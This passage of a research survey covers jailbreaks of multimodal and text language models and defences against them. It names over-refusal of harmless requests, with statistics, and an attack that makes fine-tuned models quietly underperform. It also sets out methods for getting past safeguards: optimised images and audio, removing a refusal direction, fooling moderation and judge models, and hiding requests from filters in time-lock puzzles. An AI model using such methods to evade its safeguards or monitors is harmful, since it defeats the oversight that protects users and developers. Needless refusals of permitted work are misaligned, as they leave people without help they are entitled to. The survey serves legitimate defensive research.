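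Text does not allow such small steps because tokens are discrete. A prompt of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements. The gradient gives only a rough guess at which of them would help, because a vector slightly further along the gradient usually doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker has to substitute a real token and run the model to see the effect.

### The experiments of 2023

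Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of input in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They tried to make chatbots produce particular toxic words after a harmless conversation. For text, they used two published search methods and allowed up to 30 added tokens. The better method succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a small open model trained to avoid such output.

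This might have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, for which brute force had already found a working input. The better search method solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Attacks using altered pictures succeeded every time on all four multimodal models tested. The measure was crude, since any reply containing the chosen word counted as toxic, and the models were too weak to give useful help with a crime. LLaVA was the easiest to attack. It needed a change about a third as large as the next most vulnerable model did, although all four worked in a similar way.

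In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single picture could get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. They optimised a picture using 66 derogatory sentences, then showed it to MiniGPT-4, a model built on Vicuna, together with 40 harmful instructions. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and judged them by hand. For comparison, they optimised a piece of text that took up as much of the model's input as the picture.

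| Harmful instructions about | Harmless picture | Attack picture, values changed by up to 16/255 | Attack picture, no limit | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The picture also worked on subjects well beyond that of the 66 sentences. The text attack was weaker in most comparisons, although finding it took about 12 times as much computing. Qi and colleagues cautioned that a better method of searching text might narrow the gap. MiniGPT-4 was also an easy target, since it complied with half of the instructions about violence and crime without any attack.

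Newer models resist the 2023 attack. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) reran it on three newer open-weight models and found an average success rate of 6.3% on 100 harmful requests, against 5.3% without any attack. But another existing image attack succeeded on 45.7% of the same requests, and the paper's own attack, which alters only a border around the user's photograph, succeeded on 52.3%. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful), the paper's attack raised the average grade of replies to harmful requests from 0.05 to 0.39 on nine image models and from 0.02 to 0.31 on three audio models. So in late 2026, an attacker who holds the weights of an open model can still get past its refusals through a picture or a sound.

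This adds little for a user with a private copy of the model, who can easily train the refusals away. It matters more when the attacker has one copy and the victim runs another, for example when a company trains a public model further for its own work and lets it read customers' pictures. Bissenali and colleagues tested a picture border designed to make a model quietly underperform. They prepared it on a public model, and it lowered accuracy by 21 to 39 points in versions of that model trained further in mathematics and coding.

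### Attacking a model without its weights

Developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights secret, so attackers cannot calculate the gradient. They can prepare a picture on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the secret one. Adversarial pictures have often transferred between image classifiers, and in July 2023 a text jailbreak found on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

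Jailbreak pictures mostly did not transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Every picture optimised against a model jailbroke it within 500 steps. A single picture could jailbreak eight models at once, but it failed on every model outside the eight. Sharing an encoder or a language model with the original target made no difference.

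The pictures did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues prepared a picture on one model and tried it on three others that had started out identical and then received extra training data. A separate model graded how harmful and useful the replies were. The grade rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on these three models, compared with 87.5% on the original target. A picture prepared on eight close relatives of a target usually worked almost as well as a direct attack. The researchers tried hard to achieve wider transfer and mostly failed, but they did not claim it was impossible.

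Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. All language models read the same words, so a change to the words means much the same thing to each. A picture reaches the language model only as vectors from its own projector, and every developer's projector produces different ones. They illustrate this with two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal vectors, each *H* numbers long, differ by a random rotation. An attacker finds the change to the first network's vectors that shifts its output most and applies the same change to the second. The typical size of the second shift, as a fraction of the first, is about

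√(2 / π*H*)

which is 1.2% when *H* is 4,096. The shift is also as likely to go the wrong way as the right one. The chance that it reaches even a tenth of the original size, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They optimised text on two multimodal models at a time and tried it on 14 others. The text always worked on some of the 14 and never on others. Then they attacked models through their internal vectors. These attacks failed to transfer between independently developed language models but transferred between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, whose vectors were nearly the same. In models that take pictures, the vectors differed most just after the projector.

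If this explanation is right, a picture that fools one model should also fool others that represent it similarly. The results of *One Attack to Fool Them All* fit that prediction. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly using only small public encoders, without querying the target models. The altered pictures fooled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, including GPT-5.4 (77.2%), Claude 4.6 (81.6%) and Gemini 3.1 (80.9%). Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same encoders.

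"Fooled" here means that the model described a scene the attacker chose, such as a market, instead of the one in the picture. It doesn't mean that the model gave forbidden help. The two results are therefore compatible. Altered pictures can now change what an unseen commercial model recognises, but there is much less evidence that they can switch off its refusals. A plausible reason is that models must recognise markets in broadly similar ways to be useful, but nothing makes their refusals respond to the same pattern of pixels.

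Changing the pictures given to a model can still defeat a safeguard. Nie and colleagues got unsafe pictures past content moderation, and letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent this and sometimes made the attack stronger. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that slight changes to a picture could also raise the safety scores that models acting as judges gave it. A developer who uses a second multimodal model to screen pictures for the first may therefore be adding a filter with the same weakness.

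### Gaps in safety training

Many failures of multimodal models need no optimisation. The model refuses a request in text but answers the same request when part of it appears in a picture. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with 972 unsafe requests, each written both as text alone and as text with a picture. With the picture, the refusal rate was about 32 percentage points lower on average for four open models, and 26 and 22 points lower for the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

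When Zhang and colleagues asked the two commercial models to compare the versions, both judged at least 97% of the unsafe pairs to have the same intent, which suggests that the picture had not simply made the request vaguer. The replies also mostly addressed the harmful request, so the models had understood it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the open models. They found a boundary among the internal vectors, and the models usually refused inputs that fell on one side of it. Unsafe text fell on that side, but most unsafe requests with pictures did not. When the researchers moved the vectors of a request with a picture to the refusal side, the model refused, even if the request was harmless. Training on text had therefore produced a working refusal mechanism that pictures usually failed to trigger. A small amount of further training moved unsafe requests with pictures to the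 refusal side and raised the average refusal rate to 99%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%.

Adding written safety guidance to a request is a weaker remedy. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) added such guidance as text to 100 harmful requests and gave them to three open models that reason before they answer. Moving the harmful instruction from text into a picture raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% on one model, from 2% to 21% on another and from 25.3% to 39.2% on the third.

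The same gap appears in tests of stronger models. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, prepared attacks on open models and tried them on the leading commercial models of mid-2026, with 1,100 attempts per type of attack. Three of these types put harmful text inside the picture.

| Model | Success of the three types with harmful text in the picture | Success of the two other types |
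|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71–85% | 38–49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15–78% | 26–39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–66% | 38–53% |

These rates are better for comparing attacks than for estimating danger, because an automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and the replies often mixed some harmful content into a long and otherwise harmless answer. The rates also show that text attacks still transfer between models when the text is in a picture. GPT-5.5 can read text in images, so nobody needed to find a pattern of pixels that worked on it.

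The results for successive versions of Claude suggest that developers can close such gaps one at a time. One type of attack succeeded on 56% of attempts against Opus 4.6, 3% against Opus 4.7 and 15% against Opus 4.8. The success rate of another type barely changed, at 71%, 63% and 67%. Gallivanone and colleagues tested the models as the company deploys them, including its filters, so the improvement may not be due only to better training.

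Speech has similar gaps, although researchers have studied it far less. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues catalogued in detail, 58 involve pictures or video and nine involve sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested the same kind of jailbreak on older models in text and in speech. The jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4o Realtime rose from 44% in text to 58% in speech on one set of requests, and from 40% to 67% on another. But another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was slightly less vulnerable to speech than to text.

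*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that harmful requests in plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time. When attackers could search through different-sounding versions of the same request, the rate reached 45.8%. A filter on the input caught openly harmful speech but did worse against these searches. Further protection led to many more refusals of harmless requests.

This last attack partly fits both causes. Better safety training on speech would probably help, because the words are the same in every version. But the attack also exploits the continuous input, since the same written sentence can sound an endless number of ways.

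### What more training data can fix

A developer can reduce a gap in coverage by collecting unsafe requests in the missing form and training on them, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their 99% figure measures average-case reliability. It shows that a model can learn to treat a harmful picture like harmful text, but refusal learned this way can be no more robust than the refusal of text that it copies.

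The equivalent remedy for optimised pictures is adversarial training. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built models around encoders adversarially trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. Under strong attack, these models' accuracy on questions about pictures was on average 11.7 points higher than that of models with earlier robust encoders. Adversarially training the whole model added another 4.3 points, but the same training made a model with an ordinary encoder worse, whether or not it was under attack. The robust models also produced much less toxic text when shown jailbreak pictures, although their training had included none.

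So data helps with both causes but has not removed the second. Even image classifiers, which have a simpler task, are still far from robust, and the geometric theorems do not settle whether they could be.

Robustness to small changes also protects against only some attackers. A third party who wants an honest user to upload a picture has to make it look normal. A user attacking the model directly can send any picture, including a square of coloured static. Qi and colleagues pointed out that defences designed for small changes give no assurance against such users. To prevent these jailbreaks, the developer would need robustness to all possible pictures, which no one knows how to train for or measure.

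### Whether continuity is the root of the problem

The evidence suggests that pictures, because they are continuous, make attacks much easier for someone who has the model's weights. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues' attacks succeeded every time with pictures and rarely with text. In Qi and colleagues' experiment both worked, but text attacks were usually weaker and took about 12 times as much computing. These results do not fully support Qi and colleagues' broader description of the continuous, high-dimensional picture as the weak link in a multimodal model.

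Refusal also fails when the input is only text, as Carlini and colleagues expected. They reasoned from the pictures that some vectors make the language model misbehave, and that a better search might find ordinary tokens with the same effect. The text jailbreak of July 2023 confirmed their conjecture within weeks. On this view, much of the weakness is in the language model itself, and pictures are a convenient way to exploit it.

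Attackers without the weights have so far gained less from being able to adjust pictures continuously than from using words. Text jailbreaks transferred to commercial models in 2023, but optimised pictures did not transfer even to open models with the same encoder. The most successful attacks that Gallivanone and colleagues tried in 2026 used pictures to carry text. A developer who stopped accepting pictures would remove an easy route of attack and a set of training gaps, but the model would still be only as robust as its refusal of harmful text. Gupta and colleagues note that optimised pictures should transfer more easily in future if some researchers are right that large models are coming to represent the world in similar ways.

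### Closing or coarsening the channel

Blocking all image inputs is the surest way to stop attacks through pictures, but it also prevents people from asking about charts, scanned letters and medical images, and blind users from having photographs described to them. Agents that rely on screenshots would not work.

A less drastic option is to turn the input into text first. A transcript reduces every way of saying a sentence to roughly the same words, so the model's text-based refusals can be applied to it. It loses tone of voice and background sound. A written description could replace a picture in the same way. The attacks of Nie and colleagues would still work on the model that wrote the description, so an attacker could make the description false. But to jailbreak the language model, the attacker would need to get a working text jailbreak into the description.

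Providers could also keep the picture but reduce its detail. Shrinking it to 64 by 64 pixels with 16 brightness levels per color channel would leave 12,288 values, or about 49,000 bits. That is still 164 times as much information as 20 tokens carry, yet a page of print would already be illegible. A picture reduced until it held as little information as a short text would have very little visible detail.

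Another approach is to alter each picture in a way meant to destroy the attacker's pattern but keep the scene. Qi and colleagues added random noise to their attack pictures and used an image generator to clean them up. For one attack picture, this cut the share of toxic replies from 67% to between 30% and 39%, close to the 35% with a harmless picture. Malik and colleagues applied strong random changes to each picture before an ordinary model saw it. The model's performance under attack rose from almost nothing to roughly that of their robust models, with little loss on pictures that had not been attacked.

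The attacker in Malik and colleagues' test knew the model's weights but, unlike an adaptive attacker, did not know that anyone would alter the picture. Bissenali and colleagues designed their borders to survive blurring, noise and compression. They found that a defender could suppress the borders only by filtering so strongly that the model became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

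## Training refusal to withstand attack

Many researchers have tried to make a model's refusal of harmful text harder to break, and there are good reasons to try this before adding safeguards elsewhere. A safeguard in the weights stays with the model, even in products and on private servers where the developer runs no filters. The model can process the whole conversation in any language it was trained on, so it may detect a disguised request that a smaller filter would miss. It can also answer the safe part of a request, whereas a filter usually has to pass or block the whole answer. But people who have the weights can train the refusals away, so the argument for safeguards inside the model applies only to attackers who can do no more than send inputs.

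### Adversarial training on text

The most direct method is adversarial training, the one defence that lasted for image classifiers. For a language model, the aim is to find the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of [ average over *x* of [ max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*θ*, *t*(*x*), *y*) ] ]

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a refusal, and *T* is the set of attacks *t* that could disguise the request. The loss *L* is large when the model is unlikely to refuse. Training alternates between the two problems:

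1. Take a harmful request and search for the disguise that makes the current model most likely to comply.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses the disguised request.
3. Search again, because the worst disguise for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

Developers mix in harmless conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The search in step 1 is much harder for text than for pictures, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one standard method queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to find a 20-token attack. Repeating that for every training example is impractical. If developers use a weaker search, they train the model only against weak attacks.

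Nobody knows what belongs in *T* for prompts either. For pictures, it can be every change up to a fixed size. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that developers can't efficiently explore all the ways of changing a prompt that leave its harm intact. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

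The search for attacks takes less compute if the attacks don't have to be real words. Continuous adversarial training changes the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training changes vectors deeper inside the network. Both can follow the gradient, as attacks on images do. The changed vectors no longer correspond to anything a person could type, so this training protects against real prompts only if the resistance it produces carries over to text.

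### The refusal direction

A discovery about how models refuse made the search even easier. While a model processes a prompt, it computes vectors called activations. Researchers can average these over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a single direction in activation space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing this direction made chat models comply with harmful instructions from a set of 100, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

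Only someone with the weights can edit activations like this, but ordinary jailbreaks can have a similar effect. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of text attack on three small models all shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

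*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews findings from 2025 that many different directions can control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. These directions do not act as separate safeguards, however. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Coalson and Hong disabled refusal in four models by removing one direction from each.

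### Training with the refusal direction removed

Instead of running the search in step 1, Yu and colleagues removed the direction from the activations during training and taught the model to refuse anyway. Because the weights keep changing, they recalculated the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. To check that removing the direction was close to the worst possible attack, they compared it with 99 random changes to the activations. This is a weak test, because random changes in high dimensions do far less damage than designed ones.

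The training data were 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The test used 400 other harmful requests. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with the four text attacks averaged:

| Further training | Forward runs of the model per training step | Success of text attacks | Success when the refusal direction is removed | Harmless look-alikes refused |
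|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71% | 86% | 8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 42% | 70% | 12% |
| Search for attack text | 2,566 | 27% | 45% | 20% |
| Changes to input vectors | 11 | 27% | 67% | 16% |
| Refusal direction removed | 1.5 | 18% | 21% | 12% |

The new method gave the best protection and used about as much compute as ordinary training. Its advantage was less clear on Llama-3-8B, where latent adversarial training did better against two of the four text attacks. Some attacks still succeeded, often when the model answered in a language or style unlike that of the plain English prompts used to calculate the direction.

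Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer directions, even though it disturbs the activations in many ways. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. In the version with latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the standard model. After the researchers removed each version's own refusal direction, the latent version refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests and the standard one 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The third version, trained on changes to its input vectors, refused 38.1%.

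Coalson and Hong's proposal, from February 2026, is to build in the missing redundancy. They call existing refusal "fail-open", because losing one part leaves the model compliant, and want it to fail closed. Their method repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found earlier, from the activations on harmful prompts.
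3. Train the model to refuse without them, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

They applied the method to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested six text attacks, mostly on 200 harmful prompts. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Further training | Attack success | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary requests refused |
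|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| Examples of recovering from a harmful start | 11.1% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| Changes to input vectors | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.3% |
| One refusal direction removed | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| Several refusal directions removed | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

The difference in attack success between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the main advantage of the new method is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Even that advantage may be overstated, because the test used only 50 look-alike prompts and the new method had trained on 200 others from the same collection. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on one of the five models.

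The internal evidence for redundancy is stronger. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once from Llama-3-8B, the model complied with only 1% of harmful prompts. In the same test, a copy they had trained by removing only the latest direction each time complied with 97%. None of the six attacks suppressed all the active directions in the redundant model. But five of its ten directions were barely active on any prompt, so some of its refusal probably works in a way that this analysis doesn't capture.

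### Why fixed test sets mislead

Defences with attack success rates this low have often done much worse when retested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

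The original tests often reused a fixed set of attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. A defence can pass such a test by learning what those prompts have in common. Running a standard search program against the defended model is a better test, but a failed search is still weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues therefore want defences tested by adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power. They want these to include skilled people, who still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss.

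Coalson and Hong's main test partly meets this standard. Three of their six attacks ran a new search against every defended model, but only with default settings. Their 1.6% result is good evidence of resistance to known methods but weak evidence about an adaptive attacker.

### More time to reason

Another approach is to have the model reason about the safety rules before it answers. OpenAI trained two reasoning models, o1 and o3, to do this in the intermediate steps they write before answering. Yuan and colleagues describe the method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. A model receives a request together with the written safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.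 The model learns to recall the policy and apply it to new requests, so it depends less on their resemblance to old examples.

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini become harder to attack when they reason for longer. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as doing a sum while ignoring planted text, longer reasoning often pushed the attack success rate towards zero. The same happened when a web page contained instructions meant to divert the model from a user's question.

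People had less trouble when forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per successful jailbreak at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Jailbreaks found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning made the model harder to jailbreak, but about a dozen extra attempts won't stop a determined attacker.

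Extra reasoning hardly helped when an automated attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the attacker often found a wording that OpenAI's policy arguably allowed the model to answer. A model that reasons longer can apply a clear rule more reliably, but it can't settle what a vague rule means or find out what the user intends.

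The researchers also let an attacker insert vectors of any size directly into the model. The attacker's success rate quickly approached 100% as the number of vectors grew. Users can't do this by typing text, but images give them a limited form of the same ability.

Two later studies found limits on when reasoning helps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also became more robust with longer reasoning, but that longer reasoning made them less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. If that holds generally, reasoning can complement adversarial training but can't replace it.

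### Training on the safety of the answer

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method that scores GPT-5's replies for safety and helpfulness. OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to suit this method. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse prompts that seemed to seek instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate but may not give a usable procedure. It must still refuse when a user openly states an intention to cause harm.

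Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with an otherwise matched refusal-trained model on 2,000 real prompts, using outside reviewers who had not seen the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In automated grading, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about crime.

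The new training also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the training. Attack success rates don't measure this kind of improvement, because they count a vague unsafe answer and a detailed recipe as equal failures.

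These tests measured how the models handled requests, including malicious ones, but did not include an adaptive attacker. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a stricter approach, keeping the model's refusals but steering their wording towards explanations and safe alternatives.

### The price in refused harmless requests

A developer can always make a model refuse more. What matters is whether it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of both. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two with measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

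*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.56. If training raises the refusal rate for harmful requests to 99% without changing *d*′, the rate for harmless requests rises to about 41%.

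The same calculation gives rough estimates for Coalson and Hong's results if we count every failed attack as a refusal and treat the look-alikes as the harmless requests. The original models have a *d*′ of about 2.0. Training on recovery examples lowers it to 1.4 and training on changed input vectors to 1.6, so these two defences gained their robustness by refusing more of everything. Latent adversarial training raises it to 2.3 and the method with several refusal directions to about 3.0. Discrimination can therefore improve, at least against these attacks, but even the best method refused more than twice as many look-alikes as the original models did.

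Strengthening refusal inside a trained model is less promising. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions in a model's activations for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along each one produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests now refuse fairly few everyday ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 real chatbot prompts: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from 2025. Some of those refusals may have been justified.

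Refusal rates are much higher for harmless requests that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on thousands of prompts in August 2026 and separated refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's filters. The table shows the written refusals for two prompt sets that their makers labelled harmless.

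| Model | FalseReject (1,187 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2% | 7.0% |

On XSTest, an older collection of the same kind, all six refused under 3%. Developers have evidently handled the familiar look-alikes better than the new ones, so fixed test sets can overstate a model's helpfulness as well as its security.

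Filters outside the model can block more harmless prompts than the model itself refuses. On OR-Bench-Hard, filters blocked a further 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on several everyday safety topics, but it has also said that the separate classifiers on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin.

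Models differ most in how often they refuse biologists. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a protein from a more tightly controlled microbe or a toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and even if it refused all the other prompts, it must have refused at least 84% of the harmless ones.

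Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap between refusals of the riskiest prompts and refusals of harmless ones, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 65% smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's refusals mainly to the company's servers, so the Claude result may reflect the company's filters more than its training. Their score counts refusals of the riskiest prompts as correct, although those prompts also describe legitimate research.

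## The proof that some harmful prompts cannot be filtered

Developers often put a separate program, called a filter, between the user and the model. A filter can block prompts that the model would wrongly answer, and developers can update it to block a new jailbreak without retraining the model. With good enough filters, weak refusal training would matter much less. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter that uses little compute is good enough.

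The proof comes from cryptography and depends on the filter having much less computing power than the model it protects. The geometric theorems about image classifiers depend instead on how the data fill the space, and they hold however much computing power a classifier has.

### The model, the users and the filter

The proof starts with a powerful model that gives harmful answers to some prompts. The proof also uses an innocent prompt generator, a simple language model that represents ordinary users. The generator writes only harmless prompts but must be able to write a huge variety of them. Ball and colleagues think such a generator is easy to find, because millions of people use the leading chatbots and a program could imitate some of these users.

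A filter reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model. Whoever builds the filter may send the model any number of test prompts but can't see the model's weights. The filter has to pass nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

The filter must also run much faster than the model, as most real filters do. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4. It has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, because a very large filter would add cost and delay. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, adds that a filter as capable as the model could replace it. Making that filter safe would also be as hard as making the model safe.

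The attacker wants harmful prompts that are computationally indistinguishable from innocent ones. This means that no program within a given limit on running time can tell the two kinds apart noticeably better than by guessing. For every filter within the limit,

P(block a harmful prompt) − P(block an innocent prompt) ≈ 0

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts will therefore block only about 1% of the harmful ones. The two kinds of prompt do differ, and a program with enough time could separate them.

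### A message that takes time to open

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. These are quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, then chooses a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. To solve the puzzle, someone squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that, and so on *t* times:

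solution = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and take *r* = 3 and *t* = 10. The first square is 9. The next is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, and the results after that are 16, 25, 9 and so on. The tenth result is 4. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one.

The maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By a standard result in number theory, the maker can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. So the maker only has to compute 3⁴ = 81, which again leaves 4 after division by 77.

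Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen *n* of 2,048 bits on an ordinary computer. With *t* at one trillion, the maker needs about 3,000 multiplications, while everyone else needs a trillion squarings. Cryptographers have not proved that this is the fastest method, but they have studied the problem for decades. A large quantum computer could break this puzzle, though researchers have designed others that may resist one.

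The solution can also serve as the key to an encrypted message. Nobody but the maker can then read the message until someone has done all the squarings.

### Why a fast filter misses the request

Theorem 1 constructs an attacker and a matching model for any innocent generator. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The locked request looks like a string of random bits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can run the innocent generator with this string in place of its usual random numbers and get ordinary text. The model works back from the words to the string, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside.

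If a fast filter could separate these prompts from innocent ones, it could also distinguish the locked request from truly random bits without doing the squarings. That would contradict the assumption that the puzzle has no shortcut. The theorem therefore applies to every sufficiently fast filter. Testing the model on innocent prompts wouldn't help either, because the model almost always answers them exactly as an ordinary model would.

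The prompt must contain enough random choices to encode the puzzle, which takes more than 4,000 bits when *n* is 2,048 bits long. If the choice among likely words supplies about five bits per word, the prompt must be over 800 words long, so the construction could not hide a puzzle of this size in a short question.

The proof does not establish exactly how much less computation than the model a filter must use for the result to apply. If the model takes *t* steps, the proof covers filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, a request could be hidden from filters that take up to about a million. A filter with a hundredth of the model's running time would take ten billion steps, and the theorem would not cover it. The result is therefore firmer for filters that use very little computation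 than for the moderately small ones a developer might use.

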